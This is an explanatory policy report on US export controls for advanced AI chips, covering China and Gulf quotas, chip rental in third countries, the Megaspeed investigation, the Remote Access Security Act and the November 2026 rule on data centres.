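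This ceiling applies to cumulative shipments, so chips that fail in China do not make room for more. Chips that Chinese companies obtain in other ways do not count toward it. The ceiling rises with American sales, stops rising when American customers move on to a newer model, and never falls. A chip intended only for China has a ceiling of zero because it has no American sales. Each product has its own ceiling, so the policy does not limit China's total across all products.

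The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China, because the policy covers only exports from the United States and requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment there. Officials still presume denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

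The policy also sets licence conditions on remote access. The recipient must describe how it will check its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. A recipient that rents out the chips must keep military users and blacklisted companies off them. It also may not share the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. None of these conditions limits how much computing power each remote user may rent.

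BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Nvidia then made $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If these were all H200s at an assumed $25,000 each, Nvidia sold about 96,000 chips in three months. Some were probably cheaper H20s, so the mix is uncertain. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and it is unclear whether American conditions, Chinese policy or something else limits the trade.

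### Quotas for the Gulf states

In the Gulf, the United States replaced general ceilings with separate deals. In May 2025, press reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. The official announcements did not include the 500,000 figure.

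In November 2025, the Commerce Department publicly authorised sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so each authorisation comes to about 2.1 billion TPP, or 133,000 H100-equivalents. Each is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for all the licensed buyers in a country. Each is also more than the rule would have let an approved national operator hold at that date, though less than it would have allowed from the second quarter of 2026.

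The reported 500,000 chips would be a yearly limit, while the 35,000 is a one-time amount. Neither figure limits how many chips a company may eventually hold, because officials can authorise more.

### Allies outside the line

Industry and American partners and allies protested against the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The list of 18 divided the European Union. A German company could have bought 60,000 H100s for a site in Germany after signing a certificate, while a Polish company buying the same number for a site in Poland would have exceeded Poland's entire allocation and needed approval as a national operator. Chip companies and cloud providers also warned that tight limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound, which cites The Register.

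BIS's main reply was that Chinese companies could use foreign subsidiaries to avoid a rule that covered only a few risky countries. It also expected most trade to continue unimpeded, because small orders needed no licence and BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave security assurances. This reply is convincing for a university or hospital that needs a few hundred chips, but less so for a government planning a large national data centre, which would have depended on Washington's approval of the operator. The risk that buyers turn to Chinese suppliers depends on how many chips those suppliers can spare. Huawei had trouble getting enough processors and memory in 2025, but a buyer choosing a supplier for the next decade might expect that to change.

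### How ceilings age

A ceiling on the number of chips allows more computing power as chips improve. Half a million H100s have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 billion, while half a million GB300s have 30 billion. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by capping TPP instead. Its yearly limit of 26.9 million per buyer would have covered 1,700 H100s but only about 450 GB300s.

A fixed TPP ceiling falls further behind the leading developers' clusters as those clusters grow. BIS raised the national operators' allocations in steps for this reason, but they would have grown by less than a fifth between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, after growing 2.7-fold the year before. The country allocation of 790 million TPP did not rise. BIS planned to review the allocations every year, which would have kept them up to date but made companies less certain how much they could build.

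The same amount of TPP can also represent different amounts of usable computing power. The GB300 has a TPP 50 per cent higher than its predecessor, the GB200, because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, but the two are about equally fast at 8 bits. A company that works in 8 bits would therefore use up more of its allowance on each GB300 without gaining any speed.

In setting the national allocations, BIS also assumed that an operator would train a model in one country. An operator with approval in three neighbouring countries could have held 320,000 H100s in each by 2027 and linked them by fibre for a single training run, on a cluster three times the size BIS had in mind.

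### Split orders and shell buyers

A ceiling for each buyer gives people a reason to set up more companies to buy chips. Ten companies that each took the full small-order allowance for three years would receive about 51,000 H100s without a licence, slightly more than the country allocation. Because the allowance reset every January, one company could take 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

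The rule included some safeguards. It defined the buyer as the owner of the chips, so a buyer could not have gained extra allowances by sending deliveries through several middlemen. Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors, and owners could not use it to pass chips to another company in the same country. BIS would also have received a certificate for each new buyer and could have investigated a group of young companies that all ordered close to the maximum.

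But the shell companies could keep the chips, install them in the same building and rent them to the person behind all ten companies. Under BIS's long-standing interpretation, such a rental was not an export or a transfer, so it would not have appeared in any of the accounts. To catch it, officials would have had to find out who controlled the ten companies or who was using their machines.

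## Why renting chips abroad fell outside export law

Officials would have missed the rental in that example because of how BIS has interpreted "export" since 2009. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind today's regulations, gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, meaning goods, software and technology. BIS's position was that a company supplying computing power is providing a service, not exporting, reexporting or transferring an item. By 2026, Chinese companies may have been getting more than a third of their computing power from rented chips outside China.

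### The advisory opinions

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the regulations applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on many machines over the internet. The company said it could not see what its customers ran. BIS (2009) answered that the service was not subject to the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

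The same reasoning applies to the Shanghai company that rents H100s in Malaysia:

1. A seller ships the chips to the Malaysian operator. This is an export, and the rules for Malaysia apply.
2. The Shanghai company uploads its own code and data. The operator sends it no controlled item.
3. The chips do the calculations in Malaysia. They do not leave the country, so there is no reexport.
4. The Shanghai company downloads the finished model. Even if the result is controlled technology, the operator isn't its exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the download.

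BIS also told the company that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In the opinion, BIS did not discuss whether letting a new customer use a machine changes the machine's end user, which could make the rental an in-country transfer.

American rules already restricted some remote use at the time. A licence exception for computers rated by adjusted peak performance let exporters ship certain machines without a licence, but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, either in person or over a network. The company argued that its software assigned work to whichever machines were free, so nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. BIS agreed that the restriction did not apply in that case, which meant an operator could avoid a limit on remote access by pooling its machines.

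Two later opinions extended the same approach. In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could access customers' controlled data, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another law firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), observed that the first two opinions left the burden of compliance on a cloud service's user, not its provider.

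The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covered software that customers run on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS concluded that this did not export the software, even when the user was a foreign government and the program contained restricted encryption. Export Law Blog called this view "literalist" because the customer uses the program as if it were on a local hard drive, apart from a slight delay.

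BIS did eventually connect the export of technical data to access. Under a 2016 rule, storing properly encrypted data on a foreign server is not an export, but giving someone abroad the password is. BIS wrote no equivalent rule for the use of a chip.

### What the law still covered

Export law still applied to some of what providers did. A provider that sent a customer non-public software, or unpublished manuals for using the system, could be exporting a controlled item. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Separately, Treasury sanctions could bar services to particular countries or people.

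BIS could also attach conditions to a licence for the chips themselves. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that this authority covers foreign data centres that need a licence for American chips, but that officials had historically not used it to restrict rentals. The authority does not cover data centres in the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has no export licence to attach conditions to.

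Chinese companies could therefore rent chips lawfully in a third country or in the United States. Tan finds solid evidence of rental in third countries but much less information about rental in the United States. Chinese companies probably prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about some of these rentals. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence when they help a company based in Macau or a D:5 country to train an AI model:

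- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for the training
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, so that someone else can use them for the training
- providing support or services for the training, if the supplier is a "U.S. person".

In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, regardless of the amount of computing power. The guidance would not require a licence for a Malaysian operator to rent 10,000 H100s to a Shanghai company that is training a shopping assistant. But if the operator acquired eight chips to train a model that it and its supplier knew was for a Chinese military intelligence agency, the supplier might need a licence.

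Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that such documents are not regulations but do raise expectations of how carefully companies check their customers. The regulations' broad definition of knowledge applies here, so an operator cannot protect itself by avoiding information about its customers. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* treats the statement as a warning, especially to foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

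BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company had broken no rule. Listed companies generally need a licence to receive American technology, and losing access to new Nvidia chips could hurt a data-centre operator more than a fine. But the guidance did not restrict ordinary commercial rental, and the largest known deals were commercial.

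### Companies that rented

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. According to Tan, the company was training AI for finance and science. Tan considers that many chips enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

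That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but it understates what a cluster of this size can do. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. If each of INF Tech's chips is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's figure for the B200, the cluster could supply the computation used to train V3 in about three weeks.

In December 2025, Barron's reported a larger deal, in which Tencent secured 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited the deal in a letter to senators and acknowledged that it did not violate the rules, because Tencent does not own the chips. Tan puts the contract at $1.2 billion. By the same conversion, the chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, or three quarters of what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to all licensed buyers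 in a country such as Poland.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, obtained access to B200 chips through a cloud company in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. It also rents from Oracle, an American company. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer and projects that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, will reach perhaps 250,000 B300-class chips, which would equal over 600,000 H100s at 8-bit speed.

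ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to TechSpot, a data-centre executive in Singapore told reporters that renting was "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally. American cloud companies competed for the same business. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese customers Nvidia servers outside China.

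Some renters were companies the United States had specifically restricted. The Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under American sanctions for human rights violations, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

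### Megaspeed: rental and suspected smuggling

As far as anyone has reported, the chips in all these cases stayed where the seller had lawfully sent them. Smuggling is different because the chips themselves go to China without the licence they need. Investigators suspect one company, Megaspeed, of smuggling as well as renting.

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), a Bloomberg report. Megaspeed's business was supplying computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region.

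Reuters obtained internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that many were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, which agreed to pay billions in refundable deposits and arranged for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes the hardware as subject to American controls on China.

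The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it cannot be converted into a number of chips. Since 2023, a subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive such chips anywhere in the world, but not to rent them. The deposits raise the question of whether these deals are still rentals in law, because a customer that pays billions in advance for particular machines and reserves them for years is close to owning them, though it does not hold title.

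The suspected smuggling is a separate matter from renting chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and Singapore is examining possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

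At the FBI's request, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's subsidiary in Indonesia and found empty racks and no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. If those chips came through Megaspeed, that would be diversion, regardless of any rental contract.

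Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The article also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

The two problems can overlap, as the Megaspeed case shows. A data centre that rents to Chinese customers has a lawful reason to order thousands of chips, and officials abroad must then check that the chips are still in the building.

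### How much computing power China rents

Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. BIS gave no figure of its own when it issued its November 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The estimates therefore come from outside researchers.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up every source of supply. For rented chips, the author gives a range of possible sizes for each known project, such as ByteDance's cluster with Oracle, and another range for undiscovered deals. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a random value from each range and adds the values up. The median total is about 1 million H100-equivalents.

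| Source of computing power | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought lawfully from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these figures, rental supplies about 36 per cent of the total and more than twice as much as smuggling. The simulation cannot correct for poor inputs, and the allowance for undiscovered deals is a guess. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also reached a total of 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare results until they had finished. Their agreement makes the total slightly more credible, but it doesn't confirm the rented share.

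*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting what leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. Further adjustments for smaller owners give the final figure.

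Nine million is the upper limit, which Chinese companies would reach only if they rented every chip on the market. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by about 60 per cent, which implies that China has about 1.1 million of its own. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, which would make the increase 37 per cent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk does, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If that is right, smuggling and rental could be about equally important sources of computing power for China.

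Delays in communication with China probably don't make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suggests they do. The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the foreign data centre, and the tenant only has to send data in and take the finished model out. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

### The Remote Access Security Act

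The main response in Congress has been the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 statute to let the government control and license "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill would not itself require licences. BIS would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to control, and whether to set a computing-power threshold.

The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

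A month earlier, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a narrower bill in the Senate, S. 3519. The definitions differ in three ways, as Latham & Watkins and IAPS set them out:

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern", from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
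| Item | Anything subject to American export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Service | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service |

The House bill requires the Commerce Secretary to first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition also covers access that is reckless or merely negligent. The Senate text's examples of high-risk uses include surveillance that undermines human rights, tools for offensive cyber operations, and training AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or evades human oversight, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office.

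The Senate's definition of a customer includes companies located or headquartered in a listed country and people subject to its jurisdiction. A company in Shanghai clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a unit such as Apex, incorporated in Singapore with a Chinese parent, would count as headquartered in China. The answer could determine whether the definition covers much of the rental market.

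The Senate bill's definition of a service has a more obvious gap, because it covers only infrastructure. Many providers also sell platform as a service, in which the customer supplies data and a training program and the provider manages the machines. A company could train the same model on the same chips through either service. IAPS recommends adding platforms while keeping the limit to items on the control list.

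By late July 2026 the Senate had not voted on the bill. Another law firm, Freshfields, thought in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that it had a meaningful chance, perhaps as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Baker McKenzie had suggested that the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, without scheduled debate. In mid-November, ABC News still reported only that the bill had passed the House. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

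### The dispute over the bill

Supporters argue that if it is dangerous for a Chinese company to own a chip, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chip over the internet. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers add that commercial AI reaches the Chinese military quickly. They cite a Georgetown University study of Chinese military AI contracts, in which nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership. This makes it difficult to separate harmless customers from dangerous ones, as the May 2025 guidance tries to do.

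The United States has used chip licences to gain concessions from China, including access to rare earth minerals, but a licence to buy an H200 is worth less to a company that can already rent a Blackwell. Tan notes that the authority could strengthen the American bargaining position even if BIS did not use it immediately.

Opponents argue instead that Washington can cut off rentals only once, so it should save that leverage for a more dangerous moment. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China, which makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, restricted exports of rare earths. This is more an argument against using the power too early than against having it, so it applies more to BIS's later rules than to the bill.

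American cloud companies would lose customers. If ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, Oracle's loss could be substantial. Foreign operators would have to check their tenants, and some might prefer Chinese chips that come without such conditions. Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare now, which limits how fast operators could switch. But Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time, and an operator planning that far ahead may expect the shortage to ease.

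Some opponents also value what American agencies can learn from Chinese tenants, because surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. This argument is strongest for data centres in the United States and weakest for foreign operators in Malaysia or Japan, where most of the known rental takes place. Blocking only rentals abroad could push Chinese companies towards data centres that the American government can monitor, but Tan sees that as a reason to block rentals in the United States at the same time.

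A more specific problem is that the House definition is not limited to chips, AI or China. A German engineer who opens a design program on a server in Texas is a foreign person using an American item over a network, so BIS could regulate that access if the Secretary found a serious risk. Sponsors say the target is computing power for AI, but the text would let a later administration go further.

The definition could also cover the use of finished AI models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to export two of its models or transfer them to foreign nationals. It was unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model online counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access, which suggests it read the letter broadly. The House bill would probably give BIS clear power over such use, while the Senate bill, which is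 limited to infrastructure, would not.

Senator McCormick argued that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to chips. That claim was too broad for overseas data centres, because BIS can regulate the hardware they receive and what they do with it. BIS did so in November 2026, without waiting for Congress, by adding section 744.24 to its regulations. McCormick's argument is stronger for chips that stay in the United States, because a Chinese tenant can use them without any hardware being exported.

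## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve restricted customers

Section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies at once while officials collect public comments. Like the supercomputer control of 2022, it is an end-use control, but it depends on how much computing power a data centre provides and to whom, rather than on how powerful a machine is and where it is located.

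Logging in to a rented chip still does not count as an export. A news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is closer to its effect than to its legal form. BIS attached the requirement to the chips, so the licence is the responsibility of whoever ships them, hands them over or changes their use, not of the tenant. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, accordingly finds that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

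### One order under section 744.24

Suppose a cloud company in Osaka orders 1,000 H100s from an American server maker and plans to rent them all to a company in Shanghai that trains language models.

The H100 is a covered item. According to Morrison Foerster, the section applies to everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, to the computers in 4A090, and to related software and technology. It also applies to products that meet the same chip thresholds but are listed under other entries, for example because they contain encryption. If the Osaka company had ordered 10,000 H20s instead, their aggregate TPP would have been 23.7 million, but the section would not have applied because the H20 falls just short of 3A090. The new control adds up computing power only for items that meet the per-chip thresholds, so the pooling gap remains open for weaker chips.

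Building the H100s into a larger product would not exempt them from the rule. Under the regulations' de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally escapes American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. A $20 million prefabricated data hall containing $4 million of American chips would be under that limit, at 20 per cent. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 has no such exemption, so the chips would stay covered.

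The server maker must also have "knowledge" of the planned use at the time of the sale. Awareness of a high probability is enough, as under the supercomputer control. Here the buyer has told the server maker about the Shanghai tenant. More often, a seller will know its buyer but not the buyer's tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

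A tenant is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore company that signed deals with Megaspeed, is therefore restricted because its parent is Alibaba. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act left such cases uncertain. BIS has used the same headquarters test for chip sales since 2023. It confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, because its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had confused exporters, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A start-up that Chinese engineers founded in Singapore, with its headquarters there and no parent company, would not be restricted under the test as worded, even if Chinese investors held a large minority of its shares.

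The section covers both direct and indirect access, so using a middleman doesn't remove the licence requirement. If the Osaka company rented its servers to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller gave the Shanghai company access to them, the server maker would still need a licence, provided it knew about that access.

The 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, so this order exceeds the threshold by itself. A much smaller order could also need a licence, because the threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides, not to the shipment. If a site is already over the limit, a seller that knows about its tenants has to apply for a licence to send eight more chips. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed small orders without a licence.

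BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule lets American officials choose which large rentals to Chinese companies go ahead, rather than banning them.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, 300 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks (each chip has a TPP of about 40,000), or 200 of those in its GB300 racks. An operator could therefore rent up to four GB200 racks or two full GB300 racks to a Chinese customer without a licence.

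| Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Four GB200 racks | 11.5 million | 0.96 |
| Three GB300 racks | 13 million | 1.1 |
| The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3, in China | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's rental in Indonesia | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Tencent's rental through Datasection | 600 million | 50 |
| ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, as projected | 15 billion | 1,250 |

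The three rental figures are approximate because they use the GB200's score for every Blackwell chip and the GB300's score for every B300-class chip. Even a large error would leave these deals far above the threshold.

A tenant just below the limit can still train a substantial model. In 90 days, at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, 760 H100s perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

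The tenant has 1.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. DeepSeek used 2.8 million to train V3 on equally fast chips, so the tenant could complete almost 60 per cent of that training in 90 days and all of it in about five months. The largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 200 times as many operations as the tenant could perform in 90 days, and the tenant would need more than 50 years to match it.

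BIS intends the control to cover running advanced models as well as training them. Since two H100s can hold a model with 100 billion parameters, 760 of them can hold 380 copies. If each copy answers 32 people at once, the cluster can serve about 12,000 simultaneous users. That capacity is plenty for a company's own staff or a specialised product, but very little for a consumer chatbot in a country the size of China.

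The amount of useful work the threshold allows also depends on the chips. A GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, so a tenant that works in 8 bits can do about a third less work with 200 GB300s than with 760 H100s.

### Whose use counts, and at which sites

The threshold applies to the computing power that an operator provides to restricted customers, not to the data centre's total capacity. An operator with 20,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Tencent and the rest to Japanese banks provides 7.9 million TPP to restricted customers, so it stays below the threshold.

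It is less clear whether operators must add their restricted customers together. If the same operator also rents 400 H100s to Alibaba, the two tenants together have 14.2 million TPP, but neither has 12 million alone. In the rule's preamble, BIS refers in one passage to significant computing power for "an entity" and in another to significant volumes for "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. Adding the tenants together is safer for an operator and fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise one site could serve twenty Chinese companies with 700 H100s each and never need a licence. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of counting towards it as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

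On either reading, nobody adds up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten operators would have 7,500 in all, but each operator would provide only 11.9 million TPP.

BIS did close off the simplest way of splitting an order, where one operator spreads it over several of its own buildings. The rule adds together access from linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". If the Osaka company gave its tenant 6 million TPP in Osaka and 7 million in Tokyo through one system that moved jobs between them, it would be over the limit, but if it ran the two sites independently, each would be under.

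This idea of a connected system is broader than those in the supercomputer definition and the 2023 executive order, which required machines to be close together. It depends on how the sites work together, so sites in different cities can count as connected. Big cloud companies run many sites as one service, so most of their network may count as connected. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the computing power for restricted customers from the rest.

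Using separate sites could also be a way around the rule. Inference needs no link between sites, so an operator could serve a Chinese chatbot company from a dozen independent halls, each below 12 million TPP. Training is harder to divide, but a tenant could link its ten rented clusters itself, using a training method that exchanges results only occasionally. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost with such methods, its 7,500 H100s would then do the work of about 4,800 in one place. It is debatable whether the tenant's software would make the ten sites linked data centres. They would share one workload, but their operators would not be running them as a whole and might not know about each other.

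### Chips that are already installed

Operators change tenants more often than they buy chips, so a control that ended at delivery would be easy to avoid. If the Osaka company had bought its H100s to serve Japanese banks and later wanted to rent them to the Shanghai company, it would need a licence to do so, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. BIS puts the duty on the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the duty applies whether or not the holder of the chips took part in the original sale, so it also covers a company that bought them second-hand.

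The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Osaka to select videos for TikTok. The next day, it could load different software and train a language model on the same chips. The operator would then need a licence for the new use, but it may be unable to see the change if it rents out bare machines.

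Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". A big cluster can do a lot of computation in that time. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, could perform around 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations before the deadline at 40 per cent utilisation. That would use 29 times as many chip-hours as V3 took.

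The deadline is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. If an operator received its chips in 2025 and the same Chinese tenant has used them ever since, there will be no export and no change in use in February 2027, so it is hard to identify the transaction that a licence would permit. The penalty avoids this problem because BIS can restrict an operator's future purchases without showing that the existing rental is a transfer.

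Lawyers also dispute BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If an earlier rental did need a licence, operators and server makers could face penalties for deals they had good reason to believe were lawful, given BIS's advisory opinions.

BIS could answer that some rentals were never ordinary cloud services. BIS's preamble describes the existing control as covering chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in a D:5 country. That argument is somewhat persuasive against deals like Megaspeed's with Apex, because of the large deposits, but it would be weak against a provider that sold hours on a shared cluster.

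### Data centres in the United States

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", while a later passage covers data centres "wherever located". The second phrase seems to include American sites but has little effect on them, because supplying chips to a data centre in Texas, even straight from a factory in Taiwan, is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent any number of chips in the United States under this section, and can even own the building that houses them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

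The phrase "wherever located" might matter for a provider with linked sites in both places. If it gave a Chinese customer 10 million TPP in Texas and 5 million in Osaka as parts of one service, the total of 15 million would exceed the threshold, and new chips for Osaka could then need a licence.

### Five countries where most buyers need a licence anyway

Section 744.24 depends on what sellers and operators know about tenants. BIS added a second requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that depends only on the destination and the buyer's nationality. It covers any quantity of listed chips, so officials see orders before they ship and can ask who the tenants will be. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

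Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement, as long as exporters report on the sales. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Section 744.24 still applies to the exempt companies.

| Buyer and site | More than 12 million TPP for restricted customers? | Licence for new H100s? |
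|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor | No | Yes, because of the destination |
| American company in Johor | No | No, but monthly reports |
| American company in Johor | Yes | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Japanese company in Osaka | No | No |
| Japanese company in Osaka | Yes | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| American company in Texas | Yes | No |

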